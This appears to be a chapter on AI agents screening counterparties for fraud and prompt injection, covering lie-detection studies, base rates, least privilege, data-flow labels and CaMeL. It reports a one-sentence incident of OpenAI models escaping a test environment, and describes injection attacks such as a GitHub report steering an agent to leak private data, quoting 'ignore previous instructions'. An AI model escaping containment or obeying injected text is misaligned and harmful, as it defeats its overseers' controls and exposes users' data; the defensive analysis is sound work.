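Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested whether these models are less likely to accept everything as true. They gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts.

The main comparison paired a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one from each of three companies. On average, the reasoning models judged 59% of the reviews truthful and the non-reasoning models 71%. The pattern held for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reasoning alone does not explain the difference, because the pattern reversed for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model R1 judged 79% truthful against 55% for V3, and because OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, caught at most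 8% of the fakes with two of the prompts.

The most accurate model, o3, classified 74.5% of reviews correctly when the prompt mentioned that a review might be deceptive. It did about equally well on genuine and fake reviews, so its accuracy did not come from favoring one answer. This is much better than the human average, and o3 received no worked examples. But the reviews date from 2011 and were probably in the models' training data. Barkett and colleagues think this had a negligible effect, though they did not test it. They also tested the models only on reviews.

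The same mention of deception had a very different effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a neutral question, it judged 66.5% of the reviews truthful and was right 69.5% of the time. When the prompt said that the text might be deceptive or truthful, the share it judged truthful fell to 29% and its accuracy to 59.5%. These figures imply that it wrongly judged about 14% of the truthful reviews deceptive with the neutral prompt and about 60% when the prompt mentioned deception. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, judging more than 90% of the reviews truthful both times. A developer who adds a warning about fraud to an agent's instructions therefore can't assume that the agent will get better at detecting it, or even that its judgments will change.

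The newest models in any of these lie detection tests are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from Markowitz and Levine's experiment. None of the tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The improvement from GPT-4.1 to o3 suggests that those models may find cues that earlier ones missed. But even a stronger model can't detect a lie from a message that contains no trace of it.

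### Court transcripts and trained classifiers

Miah and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, the transcripts of 121 clips from real trials, and it correctly classified 79.55% of them as truthful or deceptive. The speakers had a lot to lose, unlike most participants in laboratory studies, so the result supports the view that serious lies are easier to detect.

GPT-4o reached almost 80% only when the prompt contained the most similar clips from the rest of the collection, along with their labels. It scored 67.6% without examples and 71.7% with randomly chosen ones. Some speakers appear in more than one clip, so a similar example could come from the same person. Markowitz and Levine used the same collection without examples, and their four models together averaged between 56% and 64% under six of the seven theories.

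The labels are also uncertain because they were inferred from trial outcomes, with a guilty verdict treated as a sign of deception and an acquittal or exoneration as a sign of truth. A model that agrees with these labels may be recognising what persuades a court, or which side of a case a speaker is on. With only 121 clips, chance alone could move the score by about seven points in either direction.

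The models' explanations suggest that they use much the same cues as people. In Miah and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 of the statements about friends and enemies and called all 16 deceptive, but 11 were true. One of these speakers had referred to "that whole reason" without explaining it, as people often do in conversation and customers may do when they write to a shop in a hurry.

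Classifiers trained specifically on lies and truths provide stronger evidence. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results for 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets. The average accuracy, adjusted to an even split of lies and truths, was 74.4%. This is far better than people do, which suggests that text contains some evidence of deception.

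But average accuracy has not risen as the technology has advanced. After adjusting for differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimate accuracy at about 79% for large language models and 80% for simple statistical methods. Structured methods in which people score statements by hand reach about 70%, as do interviews designed to make lying more demanding. The researchers interpret the similarity of these results as a sign that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, at least with current methods.

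Accuracy in practice will probably be lower than 74.4%. Estimated accuracy was about five percentage points lower when researchers tested a program on a different dataset from the one they trained it on, and they tested only 24% of the programs this way. Only 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth could be fully verified, and over 40% dealt with fake reviews. The programs also performed poorly when the mix of lies and truths was uneven. When nine out of ten statements belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would get by always choosing the larger class.

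A shop could train a classifier on its own past refund claims, so the classifier wouldn't have to transfer from one dataset to another. But the shop would still need to know which claims were false. Its records would list undiscovered frauds as honest claims, so the classifier would learn mainly to recognise the kind of fraudster the shop already catches.

The shop also cannot rely on an employee to correct the program's mistakes. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements with verdicts from a fictitious lie detector. The detector was 54% accurate for some participants and 89% accurate for others, and the researchers told them so. People relied more on the accurate version, but they departed further from its verdicts when it was confident, especially if it had accused someone of lying. Their changes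 made the verdicts less accurate or did not help. The researchers attribute this partly to people overestimating their own ability to detect lies, and suggest that reluctance to accuse someone also plays a role.

### Filters for incoming text

An AI firewall, or prompt-injection filter, checks text for attacks rather than lies, because a malicious instruction need not contain a lie. It labels each email, web page or customer message, or scores how likely the text is to be an attack. The developer chooses a threshold, and software blocks or flags anything that scores above it.

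Filters are well suited to catching blunt attacks because the evidence is in the text. There is little reason for an ordinary invoice to contain hidden sentences addressed to an AI assistant. A filter can recognise that pattern without working out what the sender believes, so the poor results on detecting lies do not show that filters also fail against blunt attacks.

Filters produce false positives because harmless text can look like an attack. A customer who writes "please ignore my last message and use this address" may be correcting a typing error. A security newsletter may quote an injection to warn its readers, and office email often contains instructions to forward, approve or delete things. A filter's measured false positive rate therefore depends on which harmless text its developer tested it on. A filter could allow every article in an encyclopedia and still block a lot of legitimate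 email.

For this reason, a single published rate is of limited use to someone choosing a filter, who needs to know what share of harmless messages it would flag in the agent's own inbox. If that share were 1%, the filter would flag about two of every 200 harmless emails. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, as happened when Markowitz and Levine changed the theory in their prompts.

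A filter that reads only the incoming text also has no access to what the principal asked for, which can determine whether an instruction is an attack or part of the job. Suppose an email says, "Send the signed contract to this address." If the user has told the agent to follow the supplier's instructions for returning the contract, the agent should do it. If the user only wanted a summary of the day's emails, the same sentence could be an attempt to steal a document. The filter must give the email the same score in both cases.

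Developers can give the model more context, such as the user's request, the sender's history and the action the agent is about to take. This should make the model's judgment better informed. It also shifts that judgment from what the sender wants towards whether the action fits the task.

Published detectors have done much worse once attackers adapted to them. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), a trained lie classifier fell below 50% accuracy on reworded versions of statements it had classified correctly. Injection filters may have the same weakness. This is an inference from lie detection, but it fits OpenAI's report that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks.

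### From detecting lies to judging intent

None of these lie-detection experiments tested whether a model could tell if someone meant harm. Many of the people who lied did so at a researcher's request, without any ill will toward their readers. How far the results apply to intent screening depends on how the other party's aim relates to what they say.

The results apply most directly when the harm consists of a lie that the agent cannot check. When the fraudster reports an intact £15 mug as broken, for example, the agent can recognise the harmful aim only by recognising the lie. If models are poor at detecting short, plausible lies, they will be poor at detecting this kind of fraud. None of these studies tested refund claims, so it remains uncertain whether such claims resemble the statements in the experiments.

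The results are much less informative about a thief who gives true order details and asks for the refund to go to a new card, because there is no lie to detect. The warning sign is the request itself. A language model can easily notice the change of card, but honest customers also replace their cards, so the change does not establish what the person intends. A model might judge intent in such cases better than it detects lies, but its accuracy on hotel reviews cannot show whether it does.

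A careful attacker's aim is probably also hard to infer from an ordinary message, because aims are hidden just as beliefs are. Someone who wants to conceal either can imitate honest writing, as in OpenAI's example of an office memo.

An agent may also have more information than the models in these experiments had. Markowitz and Levine point out that their task ruled out evidence and confessions, which they consider the two best ways of catching a liar. A shop's agent with access to the payment record and the customer's past claims could do far better than 54.6%.

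Instructions probably shift a model's leaning in this setting too, because the effect does not depend on the kind of hidden fact the model has to guess. An agent told to watch for fraudsters may refuse more customers without getting better at identifying the fraudulent ones. A shop could test this by running past claims that it has since confirmed as honest or fraudulent through the agent, with and without the warning. If refusals rise as much among the honest claims as among the fraudulent ones, the warning has only made the agent more likely to refuse.

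## How base rates and error costs decide whether a verdict is useful

An agent that screens refund claims needs to know how likely a flagged customer is to be a fraudster. This depends on how well the screen works and on the base rate, which is the share of all customers who are fraudsters. When fraudsters are rare, even a very good screen can flag more honest customers than fraudsters.

### Bayes' rule for a flagged customer

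Call the base rate p. Let s be the share of malicious counterparties that the screen catches, and f the false positive rate, the share of honest counterparties that it flags by mistake. The screen correctly flags a fraction sp of all counterparties and wrongly flags a fraction f(1 - p). Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flagged counterparty is malicious:

chance of malice after a flag = sp / (sp + f(1 - p))

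Suppose that 10,000 customers each report a missing refund, and that 1% of them are lying to get a second payment. The shop relies on a judge who does as well as the average person in lie-detection experiments, recognising 47% of lies and mistaking 39% of truths for lies. This judge flags 47 of the 100 liars and 3,861 of the 9,900 honest customers. Only 1.2% of the flagged customers are lying, compared with an expected 1% if the shop picked customers at random.

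A far better judge might catch 95% of the shop's fraudsters and wrongly flag only 1% of its honest customers. It would flag 95 of the 100 fraudsters and 99 of the 9,900 honest customers. It would be right about 99% of all customers, but only about 49% of the people it flagged would be fraudsters.

Odds make it easier to compare pieces of evidence, because a flag multiplies the odds of malice by s/f whatever the base rate. That factor is 1.2 for the average human judge and 95 for the strong one. A plain fact about a transaction can be stronger evidence than the average human judge's flag. Fortune (2015) reported a survey in which retailers put fraud at 3.5% of holiday returns but 10% of returns without a receipt. On those figures, a missing receipt triples the odds of fraud. However, the retailers were estimating, and they may suspect such returns partly because the receipt is missing.

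### Why accuracy rises among honest people

In 2001, Hee Sun Park and Levine published a model of how accuracy in lie-detection experiments depends on the base rate. As Levine sets it out, overall accuracy is the accuracy for truths times the share of statements that are true, plus the accuracy for lies times the share that are lies. With the human averages, this gives:

accuracy = 0.61(1 - p) + 0.47p

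The judge's accuracy is 54% when half of the statements are lies and almost 61% when only 1% are, although the judge is no better at telling lies from truthful statements.

*Marketing Deception* (Serota, 2011) describes a 2006 test of the model. Each group watched eight recorded interviews, and the number that contained lies varied by group from none to eight. Accuracy rose with the share of honest interviews, and the model's predictions fell within the margin of error. Serota then tried the model on marketing claims. A straight line fitted to the results rose from about 52% accuracy when all eight claims were false to about 65% when all were true. The model predicts a straight line, but a curve fitted better, so the model seems to describe advertising only roughly.

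Some researchers doubt that the Park-Levine model holds in conversation. According to *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to the researcher Burgoon, the rival interpersonal deception theory holds that people notice whether others are being truthful. Under the Park-Levine model, people are largely insensitive to others' honesty, whether or not they take part in the exchange. Levine, Clare and colleagues ran three interactive experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, for *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. In all three, accuracy rose with the share of honest messages, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

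A shop choosing a screen therefore needs to know s and f separately, and it needs an estimate of its own base rate.

### Axelsson on intrusion alarms

Computer security had already faced the same problem in intrusion detection, where software searches a network's activity logs for signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen users that logs 1,000,000 records a day. If there were two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, 20 of the day's records would be evidence of an attack, or 2 in every 100,000.

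Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited much more by their false alarm rate than by the share of attacks they catch. In the refund example, too, raising the strong judge's catch rate from 95% to 100% would increase the share of its flags that are right only from 49% to 50%, while cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase that share to 91%.

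False alarms also change how people respond to real ones. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Attackers can exploit this by striking during normal operations, when staff are used to false alarms. Although false alarms do not fatigue a language model, the employee who has to review its flags may stop trusting them.

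Axelsson called the assumed numbers in this example subjective and compared them with published tests of real detectors. Systems that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target, but their detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks.

### What the two errors cost

Whether a 49% chance of fraud justifies a refusal depends on the cost of each error. Let c be the cost of refusing an honest counterparty and L the loss from a successful attack. If a counterparty is malicious with probability q, refusing costs (1 - q)c on average and accepting costs qL. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

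q > c / (c + L)

Suppose a wrong refusal costs the shop £10 in complaints and lost custom, and a fraudulent refund costs it £60. The shop still owes an honest customer the £60, so withholding it isn't a gain. The shop should therefore refuse when the chance of fraud exceeds 10/70, or about 14%. The chance of fraud is well above that threshold after a flag from the strong judge, but far below it after a flag from the average human judge.

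Paying all 10,000 claims would cost the shop £6,000 in fraud. If it refused every claim the human judge flagged, it would lose £38,610 through wrong refusals and £3,180 to the 53 fraudsters the judge missed. With the strong judge, the two kinds of error would cost £1,290 in total.

Other prices could favour the human judge, but only in the narrow range where L is between 82 and 114 times c. A verdict has value only if it changes what the shop does. There are 99 honest customers for each fraudster, so with no judge the shop should pay everyone when L is less than 99 times c and refuse everyone when it is more. The ratio is 82 to 1 among the customers the human judge flags (3,861 to 47) and 114 to 1 among those the judge clears (6,039 to 53). The shop should therefore pay even the flagged customers when L is below 82 times c, and refuse even the cleared ones when L is above 114 times c.

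For the strong judge, the corresponding ratios are 99 to 95 among flagged customers and 9,801 to 5 among cleared ones. So its verdict matters whenever L is between about 1 and 1,960 times c, a range that covers many ordinary transactions.

The human judge saves little even inside its narrow range. Any judge is most valuable when L is exactly 99 times c, where paying everyone and refusing everyone cost the same. At that point the human judge would cut the shop's losses by 8%, compared with 94% for the strong judge. The 8% is the share of fraudsters the human judge flags (47%) minus the share of honest people it flags (39%).

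The upper limit matters for agents that can do serious damage. Suppose an agent can make a £100,000 transfer and a wrong refusal costs £20. L is then 5,000 times c, which exceeds the strong judge's limit of 1,960 at a 1% base rate, so the principal should not allow the transfer even to a counterparty the judge has cleared. Here missed attacks matter more than the false alarms Axelsson stressed. A judge that caught 99% of malicious parties instead of 95% would raise the limit to 9,801 and make the transfer worthwhile. The principal could also lower L by capping the loss, without improving the judge.

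### Checking a claim instead of refusing it

Refusing every flagged claim, as we have assumed so far, is a harsh response to weak evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security, where acting on every alarm wastes resources because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. Similarly, a shop can hold a flagged claim while an employee investigates.

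If each check costs £2 and always shows whether a claim is fraudulent, investigating the strong judge's 194 flags costs £388. The five fraudsters it misses cost another £300, bringing the total to £688, about half the cost of refusing everyone it flags. Checking the 3,908 claims the human judge flags would cost £7,816 and stop 47 frauds worth £2,820. Checking the same number of claims at random would stop about 39 frauds.

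Cheap checks reduce the need for a judge. If it costs a penny per claim for software to look up the earlier refund, the shop can check all 10,000 claims for £100 and doesn't have to choose which ones to check. A judge is more useful when each check is expensive, such as when an employee has to inspect a returned parcel.

### Measured base rates

The 1% in these examples is an assumption, and estimates of real rates vary widely. The National Retail Federation's figure of 9% for fraudulent returns comes from merchants who track return fraud, and they may track it because they have more of it than other merchants. The figure also counts returns rather than customers, and a few customers may make many of the fraudulent returns. In the same survey, 85% of merchants said they used AI or machine learning against return fraud, but only 45% thought these tools alone were truly effective at preventing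 it.

Attacks on agents that browse the web appear to be much rarer per page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. An agent that read 1,000 of these pages a day, chosen at random, would come across an injection about every four months.

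Many of those injections pose little danger to the agent's principal. After adding results from two other search tools, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections, some with more than one purpose. More than half were meant to make the model produce rubbish, such as random numbers. 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose bots. Only 157 were meant to make the system run harmful commands, and 13 to extract secrets or the system's own instructions. As with returns, the base rate depends on what the principal counts as malicious.

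The search also shows that a simple filter can work at a very low base rate. The phrases appeared on 20,350 pages, and 48% of those pages contained a real injection. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in a page's HTTP headers, which browsers receive but do not display, as a real injection. The filter wrongly flagged fewer than 1 page in 100,000, about the rate Axelsson asked for, because few harmless pages contain such phrases. Nobody knows what proportion of all injections the phrases caught, and they would have missed an attack written as an ordinary office memo.

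A broader test would have done much worse. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that a security company scanned 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, and 30 that attempted an injection. An agent that treated every such header as an attack would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) found that most pages flagged by a simple phrase search were harmless, and many were research papers or security articles about prompt injection. Google had Gemini classify the intent of the suspicious text, then had people review the results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although the attacks were mostly crude.

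The table compares the two judges at several base rates. The last two columns give the range of L, in multiples of c, in which each judge's verdict can change the best decision.

| Base rate | Human judge's flags that are right | Strong judge's flags that are right | Range of L for human judge | Range of L for strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in most experiments | 55% | 99% | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.01 to 20 |
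| 9%, returns in 2025 | 11% | 90% | 8 to 12 | 0.1 to 200 |
| 3.5%, holiday returns in 2015 | 4% | 78% | 23 to 32 | 0.3 to 546 |
| 1%, the worked example | 1.2% | 49% | 82 to 114 | 1 to 1,960 |
| 8 per million, web pages with injections | 0.001% | 0.08% | 104,000 to 144,000 | 1,300 to 2.5 million |

The last row overstates the danger of a single page, because most injections fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models reading plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time, and the rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. If only 1 attack in 100 succeeds, the average loss from reading a malicious page is a hundredth of L, and the agent can be correspondingly less strict.

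None of these figures measures what share of the customers or emails that reach a working agent are hostile. The web scans also leave out private messages and most social media. A shop would have to estimate its own rate by investigating a random sample of claims, including some that its agent accepted without suspicion.

### Attackers choose whom to approach

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to the agent they face. Google observes that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits. It expects more attacks because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work. An agent that can send money will probably attract more attacks than one that can only summarise pages, so p and L tend to rise together.

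A screen can also deter fraudsters, which the calculation of its value left out. Against the strong judge, a fraudster who claims £60 succeeds 5% of the time, for an expected gain of £3 per attempt. If the time and risk of an attempt outweigh that gain, a rational fraudster goes elsewhere. Against the average human judge, the expected gain is about £32. Refusing 39% of customers at random would reduce it from £60 to £37, so very little of the average human judge's deterrent effect comes from skill.

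Deterrence makes the remaining flags less reliable. If the strong judge scared off nine out of ten fraudsters, the base rate would fall to about 0.1% and only about 9% of its flags would be right. A manager who saw mostly false alarms might switch the screen off, which would give the fraudsters a reason to return.

### Repeated attempts

A fraudster the agent refuses can open another account and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the strong judge, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 - 0.95^20, or 64%. At least one of five attempts would get past the average human judge 98% of the time.

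Real attempts are rarely independent. The same message may get the same verdict each time, in which case resending it achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than calculated. Axelsson expected intruders to study commercial detectors and vary their methods to evade detection, and reworded lies have since defeated a trained lie classifier.

Repeated attempts also raise the base rate of fraud among requests. If 100 fraudsters each tried 20 times while 9,900 honest customers each wrote once, fraudsters would be 1% of the people but send 17% of the requests. The shop can spot repeated attempts by linking requests that share a card, address or order number. This helps because a twentieth claim for the same £60 is suspicious however convincing the story is.

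Blocking everyone after one refusal would stop the retries, but it would make each false positive permanent. If the shop instead allows one appeal, and the strong judge's second verdict is independent of its first, the number of honest customers blocked falls from 99 to about 1, while the number of fraudsters blocked falls only from 95 to about 90. The appeal is worthwhile if the judge's mistakes are random, but it doesn't help a customer whom the judge misreads every time.

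### Unequal false positives

Some honest people are repeatedly misjudged because they seem dishonest. Levine attributes differences in how honest people seem to a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions, but those findings come from people judging other people. A language model that reads messages could make the same mistake if it associates dishonesty with an unusual style, such as that of a second-language writer.

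A low average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a tenth of the shop's customers write unusually but are no more likely than others to be fraudsters. The strong judge wrongly flags 5.5% of the honest people in this group and 0.5% of the honest people outside it, which still averages 1%. The unusual writers then receive 54 of its 99 false positives. Only 15% of the flags on unusual writers are correct, compared with about 66% for everyone else. That 15% is barely above the 14% at which refusal becomes worthwhile. If many shops use the same model, they may all refuse the same honest people.

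A shop can look for this by comparing false positive rates between groups of customers whose claims it has confirmed as honest. It should also consider whose losses it counts, because the £10 cost of a wrong refusal covers only the shop's losses. An honest customer who never gets the refund loses another £60, and including that loss raises c to £70 and the threshold for refusal to 54%. Even an average flag from the strong judge, which has a 49% chance of being right, would then not justify refusing the refund.

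## How permission checks and data-flow rules limit an agent

The payment software in the refund example follows principles that computer scientists worked out in the 1970s and 1980s, when many people shared one computer and one user's program could damage another's files.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Levchenko was still teaching students from that list in *Principles* (2017).

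Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. An agent that answers questions about deliveries needs to read the delivery records but doesn't need a tool that issues refunds. Without that tool, it can't issue a refund even if someone persuades it to try.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. The system must therefore reliably identify the source of each request, and its designers should be wary of reusing earlier results to save time. If the shop's software finds at 10:00 that an order has not been refunded and reuses that answer at 10:05, it may refund the same £60 twice.

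Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what is permitted and refusing everything else. An error in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas an error in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes a program that used its legitimate authority for the wrong purpose. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

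The compiler had permission to change the billing file, but the user did not. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given file. That made it a confused deputy, a term David C adapted for language models.

Hardy considered having the compiler look for suspicious file names but rejected the idea because the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and users sometimes had good reason to write to that directory. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases in email has the same problem. Hardy's solution was capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability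 for it.

The user may have named the billing file by mistake or as sabotage, but a capability would have prevented the company's data loss in either case. Similarly, Saltzer and Schroeder argue that requiring two separate keys for a sensitive operation protects against any single "accident, deception, or breach of trust".

AI agents can be confused deputies too. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that was reading public reports about a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. One report told the agent to copy data from the user's private projects into a public one. The agent did so, using an access token that covered all of the user's projects. If the token had covered only the public project, the agent could not have read the private data.

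### A refund request, step by step

A permission check tests, outside the language model, whether the principal has allowed a proposed action. Here, the shop's payment software runs the check. When the customer asks for the missing £60, the model can only send the software a proposal, in a fixed format, to refund £60 on this order to the original card.

The software identifies the customer from their login, regardless of the name in the message. It then checks the shop's rules to see whether this agent may issue refunds, up to what amount and to which cards. Finally, it checks the payment records to confirm that the order belongs to this customer, that they paid at least £60 for it and that no earlier refund went through.

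The software checks the records without reading the customer's story. If everything matches, it pays. If the records show a completed refund, it blocks the payment and returns the reason to the model, which can tell the customer when the money arrived. If the records are unclear, for example because the bank has reported the card closed, it sends the case to an employee.

Google has described a more general version, which Willison (2025) quotes in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*. A "policy engine" intercepts each action the agent tries to take and allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. The decision can depend on whether the action is irreversible or involves money, and on whether the agent has recently read untrusted material. In one example, the engine blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500.

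Such a check guarantees that the agent can't act outside the rules, however badly someone has misled the model. The guarantee holds only if the records are accurate, the rules match what the principal wants and the agent has no other route to the money. The software enforcing the limit must also work. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the only program connecting it to the outside.

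### Least privilege on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is widely used to measure how well such limits stop attacks and how much they hinder the agent's work. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack (workplace chat) accounts, and 35 attacker goals, pursued through injections in the emails, files and web pages that the agent's tools return. The benchmark separately scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

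Alhindi used the banking and Slack tasks to test least privilege with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model always saw descriptions of every tool. In one condition it could use all of them, and in the other the core of the operating system refused any call to a tool that the task didn't require. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time with full access and 7% with restricted access. Attacks led the model to try blocked tools 2,095 times, and every attempt failed.

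When there was no attack, the agent completed 68% of its tasks with full access and 58% with restricted access. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. The model sometimes tried to use a tool that the task did not strictly need, and the refusal could keep it from completing the task.

Alhindi also simulated an attacker with complete control of the agent by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attack needed. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when it had full access, and the restrictions stopped 181 of those attacks. This tests the restrictions more harshly than an attack that has to fool a model, because the model's judgement can't help stop it.

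All the attacks that got past the restrictions used only tools the task required. About half sent money to the attacker with the payment tool, which the agent needed to pay a bill. Limiting which tools an agent can use is not enough if the harm depends on the recipient.

The restrictions were also close to ideal, because Alhindi took each task's list of tools from the benchmark's model solution. A real principal has to decide what an agent may do before knowing exactly what each task will involve, and would probably grant more access. Google recommends adjusting an agent's permissions to each request. Willison doubts this can work well, because the only method he can think of is to have more AI set the permissions, and an injection could influence that AI too.

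### Labels that travel with the data

To stop the payment to the attacker, the software must track where the recipient's account number came from. Information-flow control does this by labelling data and keeping the labels attached as the agent copies, combines and summarises it.

Security engineers use "source" for a place where an attacker can introduce material, such as a customer's email, and "sink" for an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as using a payment tool. OpenAI uses these terms when explaining how it protects ChatGPT. An injection does damage when material from a source reaches a sink, so a data-flow rule checks the route between them.

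*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Data derived from several inputs is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

For example, an agent might write a summary from a contract, an internal price list and a supplier's email.

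| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract from the company's files | Trusted | Company and supplier |
| Internal price list | Trusted | Company |
| Email from the supplier | Untrusted | Company and supplier |
| Summary of all three | Untrusted | Company |

The software compares these labels with a policy each time the agent calls a tool. Kolluri and colleagues consider two policies sufficient for most practical purposes. A "trusted action" policy allows a call only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make it nor any argument that must be trusted, such as the recipient of a payment. A "permitted flow" policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. If an email asked the agent to send the contract to an unknown address, the second policy would block the call, because the address belongs to neither the company nor the supplier.

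An honest supplier's email gets the same untrusted label as a thief's, so the label doesn't imply that the sender is dishonest. But somebody still has to decide which sources to trust. If the company trusted everything from its regular suppliers, it would also trust emails from a criminal who took over a supplier's mailbox.

The rules can also block harmless actions, because the labels record what data could contain. Even if the summary in the table didn't mention any internal prices, the agent still couldn't send it to the supplier.

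### CaMeL

Labels are awkward to use with a language model, because anything the model has read may affect what it does next. Once an agent has read one customer's email, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and a strict policy would stop it from doing anything important. In 2023 Willison suggested the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines this idea with labels and policies.

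Suppose an employee tells a CaMeL agent, "Read the latest complaint and refund the order if we haven't already." The planning model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but never the complaint. It writes a short program that fetches the complaint email, extracts the order number, looks up the order and, if it hasn't been refunded, returns the money to the original card.

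An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. To get the order number, it passes the email to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. It stores that model's answer in a variable, a named slot whose contents the planning model never receives. The interpreter labels the variable as coming from the email and passes the label on to anything calculated from it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the shop's policies.

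If the email also contains an instruction to send the writer a £500 gift card, it may completely fool the quarantined model, but the program has no step that sends gift cards. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. An attacker could still use this to substitute another customer's order number. A policy is needed to prevent that, such as requiring that the order belong to the sender of the email.

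CaMeL therefore guarantees that the agent only takes actions that appear in a plan made from trusted information (control-flow integrity) and that every tool call satisfies the policies. Without policies, control-flow integrity still holds, but attackers can tamper with the data that the plan uses.

The guarantees depend on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. With a customer-service agent, a fraudster could write the plan if the shop treated the customer as the user and gave their message to the planning model. The shop therefore has to supply the instructions itself and treat everything the customer writes as data.

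They also depend on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "not urgent" and changes it to "urgent" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable keeps its original value and may keep its trusted label, even though the email determined the outcome.

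### What CaMeL costs, and how later systems compare

A CaMeL agent has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. If a complaint turns out to concern two orders, an ordinary agent can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it. The planning model must also be given the format of each tool's results in advance. The agent can't do some tasks, such as "do everything on the to-do list in this email", because the list determines the actions.

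Estimates of how much these defences reduce task completion vary widely. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and similar defences reduce it by up to 30% on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that its own adapted run of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets the agent keep choosing tools as it goes along, completed 59, but a small share of attacks succeeded. CaMeL may have completed fewer tasks partly because it was running in a test setup designed for other systems. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL also took much longer than defences that filter text or add warnings to the prompt, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

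Better models lose less task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL requires the model to write a program that anticipates what the data might contain. This takes planning and coding skill, and models have been improving quickly at both.

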